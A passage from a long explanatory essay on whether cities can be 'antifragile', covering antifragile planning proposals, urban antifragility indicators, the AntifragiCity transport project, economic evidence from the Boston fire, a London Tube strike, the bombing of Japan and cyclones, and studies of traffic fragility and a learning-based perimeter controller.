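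The limited-liability example suggests a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that owners can gain from variation even if the economy as a whole doesn't grow, because lenders, taxpayers or neighbours bear part of the loss. But this works only while others can absorb the losses. Duffield questions whether capitalism still has the vigour that theories of disaster capitalism assume, and the environmental historian Jason Moore goes further in *World accumulation planetary life* (2017), an article from the Union for Radical Political Economics. Moore argues that capitalism has depended on cheap nature, including farming that produced ever more calories with ever less labour, and that climate change is now holding back yields of the world's four main cereals. If Moore is right, capital may have gained from many local crises by moving to new land and workers, but it can't escape a warming atmosphere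 that way.

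## Proposals for antifragile city planning

A city can't move away from damage as capital can, so its planners have to prepare for whatever may happen there. Blečić and Cecchini have worked out in some detail how planners could do this with antifragility as a goal. They use "planning" to mean all the ways in which people govern a city together, from building rules to housing policy.

The proposals start from a distinction between hard and soft predictions. A hard prediction is about what will happen and when, such as how many people will live in a district in 2050. A soft prediction is about how the city would respond if something happened, such as the hospital losing power if its basement flooded. An engineer can check the soft prediction today by inspecting the basement, but the population forecast can't be checked until 2050.

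### What planners should stop doing

Much of the proposal is a list of "fragilisers", or practices that make cities fragile. The most basic is making a plan that works only if an exact forecast comes true. For example, a council that lays pipes for 50,000 new residents has to pay for the pipes even if the residents don't come.

Blečić and Cecchini also object to a central authority that tries to manage every detail, though they accept central decisions that secure equal treatment or that a large network needs. If a ministry chooses the wrong street layout for every town, every town suffers, whereas one town's mistake stays local and the others can learn from it.

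Blečić and Cecchini also warn against optimisation that removes slack. A spare hospital ward can look wasteful, but it is useful in an epidemic. However, slack costs money every year. Suppose a spare ward costs 2 million dollars a year and saves 30 million in an epidemic. It pays for itself if epidemics come every ten years, but not if they come every twenty. Planners therefore need at least a rough forecast to decide how much slack to keep, although Blečić and Cecchini want them to rely less on forecasts.

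Specialisation removes alternatives. A town with one big employer is in trouble if the employer leaves. In Venice, tourism has crowded out so much ordinary life that the city has been likened to an open-air amusement park.

The last item on the list is political. "Extractive" institutions shut most people out of economic and political life, so few of them have reason to invest or try anything new. Extreme inequality can have a similar effect if poorer residents lose any real say in how the city is run.

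### Prohibitions, a shared vision and small projects

Blečić and Cecchini divide what planners should do into three planes. The broadest is the *via negativa*, Taleb's term for improving things by removing what harms them. In planning, it mainly means general, long-lasting prohibitions, usually at the level of a region or above. For example, a rule might ban loud noise at night and let owners choose any use that complies, whereas a conventional zoning plan might require a street to contain offices.

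It also means scrapping rules that waste people's effort. Blečić and Cecchini add a caution known as Chesterton's fence, after the writer G. K. Chesterton, who advised against removing a fence until you know why someone put it up.

The *via negativa* need not mean a small state. In Italy, land can become far more valuable when officials allow building on it, and the owner keeps most of the increase. This gives owners a strong reason to pressure officials, and some bribe them. Blečić and Cecchini regard this as a major source of fragility. Their scheme would allow a general rule that returned more of the increase to the public, which would be a radical reform.

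The middle plane is a *shared vision* of the futures residents want and those they want to avoid, looking three or four generations ahead. It doesn't have to be an accurate forecast, because people's belief in it can help bring it about. If enough people believe a street will become a shopping street, some will open shops there. Blečić and Cecchini take this idea from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. They also quote Pierre Massé, a founder of French economic planning, who wanted an image of the future attractive and believable enough to make people act on it.

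Their example is the 15-minute city, in which everyone can walk to everyday services within 15 minutes. They support it if councils start from the existing city and bring empty buildings back into use a few at a time. But nobody can order a café to open where it would have too few customers. They expect the idea to succeed mainly in districts that are already close to it, unless housing policy also mixes richer and poorer residents.

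The most local plane is the *space of the projects*, where councils, firms and residents try things out. Projects should be small and, where possible, reversible. One example is using paint and planters to close a street to cars for a summer. Projects also have to obey the prohibitions and fit the vision.

### One tram depot, planned twice

Suppose a council owns a disused tram depot with four halls. Under a conventional plan, it might forecast that the district will need offices, zone the depot for them, and convert all four halls at once for $20 million. If the forecast is right, the offices are worth $30 million, a gain of $10 million. If it is wrong, they are worth $8 million, a loss of $12 million.

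An antifragile plan would begin with the region's general prohibitions, such as those against building over flood channels or blocking public footpaths. The shared vision might be that everyone in the district can walk to work, a school and a food shop. The council would then invite proposals for just one hall. Blečić and Cecchini call this modular design, in which each part is useful as soon as it is finished, even if no more are built.

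For a fair comparison, suppose the first hall also becomes offices. Converting it costs 6 million because working on one hall at a time is less efficient. If the offices do well, the council converts the other three halls for 6 million each, spends 24 million in total and gains 6 million. If they do badly, the first hall is worth 2 million, so the council loses 4 million and still has three halls to use for something else.

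The table gives the results in millions of dollars when success and failure are equally likely. In the second row, the value of the offices is more uncertain, but its average is still $19 million.

| Value of four halls as offices | All at once | One hall first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or 8 | +10 or −12, average −1 | +6 or −4, average +1 |
| 36 or 2 | +16 or −18, average −1 | +12 or −5.5, average +3.25 |

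Like an option, the staged plan gains from variation because the council can choose not to continue. But it is better only if the forecast is unreliable. With the values in the first row, converting everything at once does better on average if the forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

Reversibility also has a drawback that the table leaves out. If the council offers the first hall to a baker on a two-year lease, the baker may not want to install an expensive oven, and the bakery could fail for that reason alone. Some projects, such as bridges, can't be divided into parts that are useful on their own. Blečić and Cecchini accept that their rules will apply less fully to some projects than to others. They suggest that planners who can't find a modular design should treat this as a warning that the project may be fragile.

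The depot example shows that a plan can gain from uncertainty, but that doesn't mean the city gains. Blečić and Cecchini use "antifragility for planning" for the aim of making plans that gain from uncertainty, and "planning for antifragility" for the aim of making cities that do. They want planners to pursue both, but a council can achieve one without the other. A permanent ban on building in flood channels never improves, yet it may let the rest of the city experiment more safely. A council that redraws its zoning map every year can respond to every surprise, but firms may stop investing because they can't guess what the next map will allow.

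### Jane Jacobs's two kinds of advice

Blečić and Cecchini find both resilience and antifragility in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), Jane Jacobs's attack on the planners who were clearing and rebuilding whole districts. Jacobs warned that success can ruin a lively district. If restaurants make the most money there, they may outbid the grocers, workshops and tenants who made it lively. She proposed measures to protect this mix of businesses and residents, which Blečić and Cecchini count as resilience because they preserve something that already works.

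For poor districts, Jacobs recommended "unslumming", in which a district improves gradually because its residents choose to stay and invest in it. She wanted money to arrive steadily, not in one "cataclysmic" rush. Planners can create good conditions for this, but they can't specify what each resident will do. Blečić and Cecchini count unslumming as antifragility because the district gains from initiatives that nobody predicted.

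They add that lively districts benefit the whole city, because new businesses and ideas tend to start in them. So keeping one district resilient can help make the city antifragile.

This helps planners ask whether to protect what is in a district or help it change. But unslumming doesn't require a shock, or even much variation. A district could improve through twenty calm years of repairs and new shops. To call that antifragility, Blečić and Cecchini have to count residents' ordinary initiative as disorder, which stretches the word well beyond events like floods and price swings.

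A district can also appear to improve without its original residents benefiting. Suppose everyone in a district earns $20,000 a year, then rising rents force half of them out and people who earn $60,000 take their place. Average income doubles to $40,000, though none of the original residents earns any more. Jacobs's version avoids this problem only if most of the original residents stay.

### Buildings that acquire new uses

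Blečić and Cecchini similarly class restoring a building as resilience and its *exaptation* as antifragility. Biologists use "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for one purpose and later served another, such as feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. A famous architectural example is the Croatian city of Split, whose old centre grew up inside the palace of the Roman emperor Diocletian. People still live and trade within the walls.

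In *How Buildings Learn* (1994), the writer Stewart Brand divided a building into six layers that change at different speeds: the site, the structure, the outer skin, services such as pipes and wiring, the layout of the rooms, and the furniture. A building is cheaper to update if its owner can replace the pipes without breaking the structure. Jacobs argued for keeping ordinary old buildings because people with untested ideas usually can't afford the high rents needed to cover the cost of new construction.

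Famous buildings that survived through reuse are weak evidence, because we hear much less about the Roman palaces that nobody reused. And a new use is a gain only if it is worth more than the old one, or than whatever people would otherwise have built there.

### What the indicators measure

To find out whether such plans work, researchers need a way to measure antifragility in cities. In *Towards antifragile cities* (2026), Arvayo-Ballesteros, Yanes-Ordiales and Ochoa-De la Torre reviewed research on antifragility in architecture, cities and regions from 2011 to 2023. They selected 52 studies and scored 26 sets of indices and indicators against 19 characteristics of urban antifragility. Each characteristic received one point for every set that mentioned it explicitly and half a point for every set that implied it, for a maximum of 26. The table gives some of the totals.

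| Characteristic | Points out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Information and knowledge | 11.5 |
| Flexibility and optionality | 10 |
| Autonomy and self-organisation | 8.5 |
| Benefits and gains | 7 |
| Intelligence and learning | 4 |
| Experimentation and risk | 1 |
| Transcendence and self-improvement | 0.5 |

The two characteristics most directly about getting better, "benefits and gains" and "transcendence and self-improvement", received only 7.5 of the 99.5 points given to all 19 characteristics. Arvayo-Ballesteros and colleagues say that the indicators have neglected experimentation and risk.

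Jacobs's unslumming scored highest of the 26 sets, with 9 out of 19 points. Its indicators are diversity, density, people's engagement with the place and gradual investment. A city could do well on all four without ever having had a shock. The runner-up, "care", consists of United Nations development goals such as those on poverty, health and clean water, so a rich and peaceful city would probably do well on that too.

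Three sets scored lowest, with one point each. Two of them, Aven's comparison of the damage a shock causes and Taleb's estimate of fragility, are much closer to measuring how something responds to a shock. They scored low because the review counts how many themes a set covers, so a precise test of whether a city gained from a flood would also score low.

*Beyond Resilience*, the paper on the cybersecurity of infrastructure, has four questions about gain that would suit cities better: whether limited variation helps, whether the system performs better after it has adapted, whether the next comparable shock does less harm, and whether recovery takes less time. The paper's own data were not enough to answer all four, and a city would need records of several similar shocks to do so.

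Most of the urban indicators instead measure things that might help a city gain from shocks, such as flexibility and diversity. Those are worth measuring, but an index that counts diversity as part of antifragility can't be used to test whether diversity makes cities antifragile, because a more diverse city would score higher by definition.

### Fifteen principles and three cities

*Post crisis Strategies* has the same gap between principles and results. It draws on earlier work to set out fifteen principles of urban antifragility, including learning from failure, redundancy, strategic diversity and "reinforcement by chaos". It then scores how strongly each of fifteen authors or teams supports each principle. The scores show what writers on the subject tend to agree about, but not whether the principles work in cities.

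The paper presents antifragility as going beyond resilience, but two of its principles are called "social resilience" and "sustainable resilience", and a third is "shock absorption". Some of the examples are also odd. Redundancy and modularity are illustrated by Rotterdam's Maeslantkering, a storm barrier that keeps the sea out, which is closer to an example of robustness. The example of rapid and flexible mobilisation is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the official response was notoriously slow.

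The paper's three success stories are Medellín, Singapore and Fukushima. Medellín had been extremely violent and became known for projects that involve residents in improving poor districts. Singapore was short of water and became expert at managing it. Fukushima suffered a nuclear disaster in 2011 and, according to the paper, now leads the world in decontamination and dismantling reactors.

These cases illustrate the principles but don't test them. Researchers would have to compare Medellín with other Colombian cities over the same years before crediting its improvement to its crisis. Singapore's water shortage was a lasting constraint, not a sudden shock, so it provides little evidence about gains from variation. In Fukushima, engineers and firms gained expertise, but many residents lost their homes, and the paper doesn't weigh the gains against the losses.

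The paper also includes examples of cities that crises trapped in decline, such as Port-au-Prince after its 2010 earthquake and Beirut after the 2020 port explosion. Taleb had used Beirut's recovery from civil war to suggest that a city could come out of destruction better than before. Beirut can therefore serve as an example of either improvement or decline, depending on the shock and the years a writer chooses. *Post crisis Strategies* acknowledges that urban antifragility still lacks clear indicators and leaves testing in real cities to later work.

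The results are clearer for Matera, an Italian city that was a European Capital of Culture in 2019. Curci and Chiffi summarise a study which found that access, public spaces and the local cultural economy improved, but that there was no significant direct reduction in the fragility of the city's heritage. A festival planned for years is hardly a shock, but the case shows why anyone who claims that a city gained from an event has to specify what improved.

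### AntifragiCity so far

AntifragiCity, a European Union project on urban transport, may produce better evidence. Cardiff University leads the project, which has a budget of 4 million euros. The original pilot cities were Larissa in Greece, Odesa in Ukraine and Bratislava in Slovakia. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* also lists Thessaloniki as a pilot city.

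Rezgui, Ghoroghi and colleagues (2025) described the project in *AntifragiCity*, shortly before its planned start in May 2025. They hoped it would reduce accidents and increase public involvement, but stated that all their results were projections. They planned to begin with a simulation of sixteen junctions and 10,000 vehicles at rush hour. Two main roads would close while demand rose by 30 percent for fifteen minutes, and a program that learns from experience would control the traffic lights. An "antifragility index" would then give the percentage by which performance after the disruption exceeded the baseline.

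That index could attribute gains from better traffic lights to the disruption, because the baseline uses lights with fixed timings. Suppose an average trip takes 20 minutes with the old lights and 16 minutes once the new program has dealt with the disruption, a 20 percent improvement. If the program would have cut the trip to 17 minutes without any disruption, 15 of those 20 percentage points come from better traffic lights. Rezgui and colleagues would have to run the new program with and without the disruption to find out what the disruption contributed.

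A later project report, *Antifragile Urban Mobility System* (2025), draws on 123 studies to propose an "Antifragility Factor" that must exceed a threshold, which differs from city to city. According to the report, the threshold is the project's own choice and not a standard, so a city's success could depend on where the team sets it.

The results so far are modest. By March 2026, according to minutes from AntifragiCity (2026), the team's simulation had identified a ring road as an accident hotspot, which the team took as support for the model. But the simulation still used simple measures of speed instead of the antifragility index, and it generated trips at random because the team did not yet have data on real journeys. The *AntifragiCity* page on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists public results that include publicity plans and a map of events that put stress on cities.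 The project has also held forums with residents, but it has not yet shown that transport in any of its cities improved because of a disruption.

### Old ideas under a new name

Planners could fairly object that most of these proposals are not new. Jacobs defended diversity and gradual change in 1961. Adaptive planning already treats plans as provisional, and tactical urbanism tests ideas with cheap, temporary projects. An economist could recommend converting one hall of the tram depot first without using the concept of antifragility.

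Blečić and Cecchini largely agree. They do not claim to have found "a new, yet unseen mode of governing urban systems", and they write that many planners already practise antifragility without using the word. They offer a framework that shows what these approaches have in common and distinguishes the aim of preserving something from the aim of letting it improve.

This answers the charge that they are passing off old methods as new, but it is also a reason to expect less from the term "antifragile". If adaptive planning and antifragile planning would both convert one hall first, the new label doesn't change the plan for the depot. It could still help a council that would otherwise consider only how quickly a district can return to normal.

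Their scheme also makes little use of the test for curvature, the most distinctive part of Taleb's idea. None of the three planes includes a step for checking whether harm accelerates as a stressor grows. Planners could add one for drains, roads or hospital beds, where engineers can model the response. For redevelopment, a council with twenty vacant sites could choose ten at random for staged projects, plan the others conventionally, and compare costs, uses and effects on neighbours after ten years.

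## What happened to cities after fires, bombs, disasters and strikes

Researchers can't assign shocks to cities at random, but some shocks have spared enough similar places to allow a comparison. Economists who made such comparisons found gains after a fire in Boston and a transport strike in London, recovery after the wartime bombing of Japan, and lasting harm after cyclones around the world.

### Boston after the fire of 1872

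In November 1872 a fire destroyed a large part of downtown Boston and killed 13 people. The new stone and brick buildings were so much grander that people at the time wondered whether the fire had done the city good. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017) used property records to investigate this question in *Creative Destruction*.

Boston was growing fast before the 1872 fire and had almost no rules on land use or building quality. Many of its buildings dated from when it was smaller and poorer. The American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) explains why owners didn't replace them. An owner paid the whole cost of a new building but shared the benefit with the neighbours, and even a marble facade earned little extra rent on a run-down street. Chicago Booth's *What can natural disasters teach us about economic development* adds that property prices were already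 rising, so owners saw no pressing need to pay for improvements.

Suppose each old building on a street is worth $50,000, including its land. A new one costs $100,000 to build. Including its land, it would be worth $140,000 among old buildings or $170,000 among new ones. An owner who rebuilds alone would have $40,000 after construction costs, $10,000 less than by doing nothing. If everyone rebuilt, each owner would have $70,000, but nobody wants to go first.

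If one building burns on a street where each property is worth $50,000, its owner is left with a plot worth $40,000 and loses $10,000. If the whole street burns, everyone has to rebuild, and each empty plot is worth $70,000 because buyers expect new buildings all around it. Each owner therefore gains $20,000.

The records fit this explanation. Land values typically did not rise where single buildings had burned in the years before 1872, but after the great fire they rose within a year, both in the burned area and on nearby blocks. The increase was about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million the destroyed buildings had been worth. Hornbeck and Keniston estimate that by 1882 buildings in the burned area were worth 67 percent more than they would have been without the fire.

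This is unusually close to the comparison that Taleb's mathematics requires. A hundred single fires spread evenly over many years can destroy as many buildings as one great fire. In the example, the single fires cost the owners $1 million in total, while the great fire leaves them $2 million better off. The response of Boston's landowners to fire seems to have been convex, at least between the fire sizes that the records cover.

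The data include only one great fire, and the landowners' net gain was only about $1 million. The calculation leaves out the goods inside the buildings, the lost trade and the deaths, any of which could outweigh that gain. The American Economic Association therefore says that a hypothetical controlled burn, after an evacuation, would have benefited landowners. It also points out that land-use rules can encourage better building without destroying anything.

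The gain also depended on a backlog of outdated buildings, which the fire used up. A second fire in 1882 would have reduced each owner in the example from a property worth $170,000 to a plot worth $70,000. The fire also did not make it easier for owners to cooperate. They mostly rejected the city's attempts to take land for wider streets, and attempts to gather all the bootmakers in one street largely failed.

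### London after the strike of 2014

Commuters can also get stuck with a worse route, though for a different reason. The London Underground map distorts distances, which makes it hard to tell whether another route would be quicker. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found that a significant fraction of commuters were not using their best route.

In February 2014 a strike by London Underground staff forced many commuters to try new routes. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015) found that about one in 20 kept the new route afterwards, and that the effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map is more distorted. This is good evidence that commuters had lacked information about their routes and gained it because of the strike.

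The strike worked much like an option. Commuters who disliked their new route could go back to the old one as soon as the strike ended, while those who found a better route could save time every working day for years.

Commuters gained as a group only if the new routes eventually saved more time than the strike took from them. Suppose a strike delays 1,000 commuters by 40 minutes each, and 50 of them find routes that save 8 minutes a day. The group loses 40,000 minutes and then saves 400 a day, so it recovers the lost time after 100 working days. The other 950 commuters each lose 40 minutes and gain nothing, unless the changes also make their trains less crowded. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the information from the strike made the network more efficient.

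As in Boston, the gain came from a backlog, here of better routes that nobody had tried. A second strike would probably reveal fewer, and a more accurate map might have revealed many without a strike. Commuters who know two routes may also cope better with the next closure, but researchers would have to study one to find out.

The same question arises whenever a disruption forces people to try something new. In later papers that cite *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Matthias Beestermöller (2017) examined demand for inter-city buses after German railway strikes, and Laura Ketter, Todd Morris and Lizi Yu (2025) examined working from home after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

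### Japanese cities after the bombing

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War was a far larger shock. It hit 66 cities, destroyed almost half of their buildings and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half of their population as people died or fled. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein asked whether this destruction permanently changed the relative sizes of Japan's cities.

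They used data on 303 cities, about four-fifths of which the bombing had left virtually untouched. Kyoto, then the fifth largest city in Japan, was one of these. The test compares how a city grew after the war with how it had grown or shrunk during it:

growth from 1947 to 1960 = b × (growth from 1940 to 1947) + other factors.

To isolate the effect of the bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain.

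If b is 0, bombed cities never regained what they lost. If b is −1, they recovered fully, so a city that fell 10 percent behind the others later grew 10 percent more than they did. A city that gained from being bombed would more than make up its loss, which would make b lower than −1.

The estimate was −1.05, with a standard error of 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from full recovery. After allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities had regained about three-quarters of their lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. There was no sign of overshooting, so by this measure Japan's cities were resilient in the strict sense, not antifragile.

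Government money explains little of the recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees were important in most cities, but their return can't explain Hiroshima's recovery, because the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population. Many Japanese feared radiation and had little reason to move there, yet the city returned to its pre-war growth trend, though a little more slowly than other cities. Davis and Weinstein think the advantages of a location, such as a river, a coast or a plain, draw people back after almost any temporary shock.

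The test measures each city's size relative to the others, so it can't detect a gain or loss that all of them shared. Each newcomer also offsets one death in the count, so a city can recover by this measure even if many of its former residents never recover.

According to lecture slides from MIT, researchers have replicated the result for German cities after the same war and for Vietnam after its war with the United States. But in theory, recovery isn't guaranteed. Allen and Donaldson (2017), in *The Geography of Path Dependence*, derive conditions under which a region's history can determine where its economy settles in the long run. Under those conditions, a large enough shock could move the economy permanently, like Holling's ball going over the rim into the next bowl.

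The results for Boston and Japan can both be true, because the Boston result is about the value of a district's land and buildings and the Japanese result is about the size of a city's population. A city can return to its old population size with better or worse buildings than before.

### Countries after cyclones

In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, Hsiang and Jina (2014) reconstructed every country's exposure to about 6,700 tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008. Countries can't choose when cyclones strike, so the researchers could compare each country's income after a cyclone with its earlier trend.

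Hsiang and Jina found that after cyclones, incomes fell below their earlier trend and did not recover within twenty years. A cyclone stronger than 90 percent of others left income per person 7.4 percent lower two decades later, equivalent to losing 3.7 years of average development. If disasters cleared away outdated buildings and machines, as the fire did in Boston, income should eventually have risen above its earlier trend.

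Hsiang and Jina point out that such losses are easy to miss because they are gradual. At the normal growth rate their figures imply, about 2 percent a year, income would rise by 49 percent over twenty years. After a cyclone of this size, it would rise by about 38 percent. A visitor returning then would see a richer country full of new buildings and might conclude that it had recovered.

An earlier study, Skidmore and Toya's *Do Natural Disasters Promote Long-Run Growth?* (2002), found that countries with more frequent climatic disasters, such as storms and floods, had higher economic growth. These countries also accumulated more human capital, meaning skills and education, and their productivity grew faster. Skidmore and Toya suggested that the risk of disasters makes buildings and machines a worse investment, so people invest more in education.

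But they compared countries with each other, and stormy countries may have grown faster for other reasons. A long coastline, for example, exposes a country to cyclones but also helps it trade. Hsiang and Jina largely avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own earlier growth.

However, the same method would miss a constant benefit of living with risk. If families in stormy countries always spend more on education, that raises income both before and after a storm. So the *risk* of cyclones may encourage some useful investment while each cyclone may do lasting harm. The evidence for the harm is stronger than for the benefit.

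*Catastrophic natural disasters and economic growth*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper based on comparative case studies, found that only extremely large disasters reduce output in either the short or the long run. This contradicts Hsiang and Jina on how large a disaster must be to cause lasting harm, but it doesn't support the idea that countries gain from disasters.

### How values can rise while residents lose

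Even if output did rise after a disaster, people could be worse off. Suppose a storm destroys a family's $200,000 house, and the family spends its savings on an identical one. National output includes the builders' work but doesn't subtract the old house, so the country appears to have produced $200,000 more even though the family has only replaced what it lost and has no savings left.

Risk can have a similar effect even before a storm strikes. The economists Bakkensen and Barrage show that disaster risk can push growth and welfare in opposite directions. For example, people who fear a storm may save more and consume less. Their savings can pay for investment that makes the economy grow, but they save because their lives have become less secure.

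Land values are also a poor guide to how residents are doing, because they reflect the rent that owners expect to collect. Suppose rebuilding raises the rent for a flat from $500 to $700 a month. The owner of ten flats collects an extra $24,000 a year. A tenant who thinks the better flat is worth only $100 a month more is $100 a month worse off, or has to leave. Many of the tenants in Boston were businesses that had been short of good premises, so some may have thought the higher rents worth paying. The tax records don't show how many did, or what happened to those who couldn't afford to stay.

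Some of a district's gain may also come from its neighbours. If shops move from an older street to the rebuilt one, land values rise on the rebuilt street and fall on the older one. Researchers would have to measure both changes to find out whether the city as a whole gained.

### The rebuilt cities people remember

Chicago and San Francisco are well-known examples of cities that recovered from destructive fires, in 1871 and 1906. Indianola, a once busy port in Texas, is much less well known. A hurricane wrecked it in 1875, and people partly rebuilt it, but they abandoned the town after a second hurricane in 1886.

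Suppose fires destroy thirty towns, and afterwards ten thrive, ten recover and ten dwindle. Someone who studies only today's thriving cities will find the first ten and conclude that fires are good for towns. Medellín, Singapore and Fukushima have the same weakness as evidence, because writers chose them after they knew the outcomes. Davis and Weinstein avoided this bias by including cities whether or not they had recovered, and Hsiang and Jina by including every country.

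Many of the famous cities were also growing already, as Boston was, so some of their improvement would have come without a fire.

### How traffic slows down

Unlike disasters, traffic varies every day. Engineers have measured how crowding affects it since the 1930s, when Bruce Greenshields studied a section of highway. In his model, speed falls steadily as a road fills up. The number of cars that get through in an hour is their speed times the number of cars per kilometre.

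The table shows this for a road where a lone car travels at almost 50 kilometres an hour and traffic stops at 100 cars per kilometre.

| Cars per kilometre | Speed (km/h) | Cars getting through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 |
| 30 | 35 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 70 | 15 | 1,050 |
| 90 | 5 | 450 |

Up to 50 cars per kilometre, adding cars increases the number that get through. Beyond this *critical density*, each extra car reduces that number. In 2008 Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo found a similar curve for a whole urban area in measurements from Yokohama. Traffic engineers call this area-wide curve the macroscopic fundamental diagram.

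*The Fragile Nature of Road Transportation Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses curves of this kind to prove that road networks are fragile. The curves measure a loss, the time drivers spend travelling, so a convex curve rather than a concave one indicates fragility.

The simplest case is a disruption such as bad weather that slows free-flowing traffic by a share r. Average travel time is then proportional to

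1/(1 − r).

A trip that normally takes 10 minutes takes 12.5 minutes when traffic is 20 percent slower, 16.7 at 40 percent slower, 25 at 60 percent and 50 at 80 percent. The first 20 percentage points of slowdown add 2.5 minutes, while the last 20 add 25. Sun and colleagues call this growth exponential, though in this formula it is not strictly so.

They proved similar results for single roads and whole networks, for surges in traffic and losses of capacity, and for both the start of a disruption and the recovery from it. Some cases are neither fragile nor antifragile, such as a recovery that stays on one straight section of the curve. The proofs assume that the curve has its usual shape, but engineers have observed that shape in real traffic, so this claim is much better founded than most about cities and disorder.

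The published version, *The fragile nature of road transportation networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds that randomness makes the fragility worse, according to a simulation calibrated with data from a real network. The European transport project AntifragiCity helped fund the paper, and its proof of fragility is one of the clearest results linked to the project so far.

*Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks* (2017) modelled the roads of 40 American urban areas and removed 5 percent of the road links at random. Delays rose by 9.5 percent in Los Angeles and by 56 percent in San Francisco. Many cities where traffic is normally slow had small increases, while some more efficient cities had large ones. A small percentage increase can therefore mean that traffic was already slow. If drivers in one city normally lose 60 hours a year to delays and drivers in another lose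 20, increases of 10 and 50 percent bring them to 66 and 30 hours. The second city is more sensitive to disruption, but its drivers still lose less than half as much time.

### A score for fragility

To compare networks, Sun and colleagues increase a disruption in equal steps, record the time lost at each step, and calculate the *skewness* of those losses. Skewness measures whether a set of numbers has a longer tail on the high side or the low side. If the losses over five steps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, they are evenly spread and the skewness is 0. If they are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 hours, a few losses are very large and the skewness is about 0.47. Positive skewness indicates fragility. Skewness is negative when the loss grows ever more slowly, and they count this as antifragile.

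Engineers can estimate the score for a planned network from basic features such as its capacity and the speed of free-flowing traffic. But it measures only the shape of the losses, so the skewness would be the same if every loss were ten times as large. A negative score also doesn't mean that traffic improved, since every step can still slow it.

### A traffic controller for growing disruptions

When a city centre has so many cars that fewer get through, holding some of them outside can help. *Perimeter control* does this with traffic lights around the edge of a district. In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) developed a program to set the lights and tested it in a simulated city with a centre and an outer ring, based on measurements from Yokohama.

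The program uses reinforcement learning: it tries different settings, receives a score for each result and adjusts to raise its score. Sun and colleagues made three changes to an earlier program of this kind. They gave it data on how quickly the number of cars was changing and whether that change was speeding up, rewarded it for leaving some spare room below the critical density, and penalised abrupt changes to the lights.

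The program trained for 50 rounds on ordinary traffic, each a simulated three-hour period. Sun and colleagues then added a disruption that grew over another 25 rounds. In some tests, up to 12,000 extra cars appeared in the centre, about a third of normal demand. In others, the centre lost up to 30 percent of its capacity. In each round they tested the program before training it on that disruption, because a real city can't practise on a disruption before it happens. They repeated every scenario 25 times.

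The table compares the new program with the earlier one at the end of these tests. "Uneven" means the disruption grew overall but varied randomly from round to round.

| Disruption | Reduction in total travel time | Skewness, new program | Skewness, earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cars | 27.6% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Extra cars, uneven | 22.6% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Lost capacity | 41.9% | 0.54 | About 1 |
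| Lost capacity, uneven | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the tests with steadily growing disruption, the new program also beat the best conventional controllers, which base their decisions on a mathematical model of traffic. At the worst disruption, total travel time was about 17 percent lower than with such a controller when there were extra cars, and about 15 percent lower when the centre lost capacity. When the new program had only the data that a real city could collect, its advantage over the earlier program shrank to 8.4 percent for extra cars and 25.8 percent for lost capacity.

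In the last row of the table, the two programs have almost the same skewness, although travel time was much lower with the new one. The centre had become completely gridlocked with the earlier program. Once traffic has stopped, each extra car adds about the same amount of lost time. The losses therefore no longer accelerate and the skewness falls, which can make a network that has already failed appear less fragile.

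Most of the new program's advantage seems to come from better information rather than spare room. When Sun and colleagues switched off the reward for spare room, total travel time at the worst loss of capacity rose by only about 3 percent. The earlier program let cars back into the centre as soon as demand began to fall, even though the centre was still too full, while the new one kept them out longer.

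A 2026 revision of the paper includes a simulation of central Zurich, based on data from about 500 traffic detectors. The new program again had the lowest travel time and skewness. Sun and colleagues used ten increasingly busy periods from 2021 as the disruptions, with up to 24.5 percent more traffic than the average for 2020. But 2020 was a pandemic year, so some of this extra traffic may have been a return to normal. They also moved the starting points of some trips to the other side of the river, because too few real trips crossed it for the controller to make much difference.

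### Gain or slower decline

Sun and colleagues write that fully antifragile traffic control "may be unattainable" and call their program only *relatively* antifragile. All of its skewness scores were positive, which means it was still fragile by their measure, though usually less so than the alternatives.

With the new program, traffic worsens more slowly as disruption grows, which is very useful to drivers but is not antifragility. For example, if drivers spend 100,000 hours in traffic on an ordinary day and a surge raises this to 200,000 hours with the earlier program, a 27.6 percent reduction brings it down to 144,800 hours. The surge increases the new program's advantage over the earlier one, but drivers still spend 45 percent more time in traffic than on an ordinary day.

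The program might still have grown stronger by learning from each disruption, but the tests can't show this because the disruptions kept getting larger. To test this, Sun and colleagues could save a copy of the program before the first disruption, then run the copy and the trained version through the same surge. They could also return both to ordinary traffic. If traffic then flowed faster with the version that had been through the disruptions, and both had trained for the same number of rounds, drivers would have benefited from the disruptions themselves.

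## States, organisations and past societies under repeated shocks

A government can often stop small political disturbances by banning protests or rescuing failing firms, but Taleb argues that this makes the next large disturbance worse. In an interview published as The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), he said "I would rather have a lot of small problems than one large problem" and gave Switzerland, with its constant low-level tension, as an example.

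### Whether calm stores up trouble

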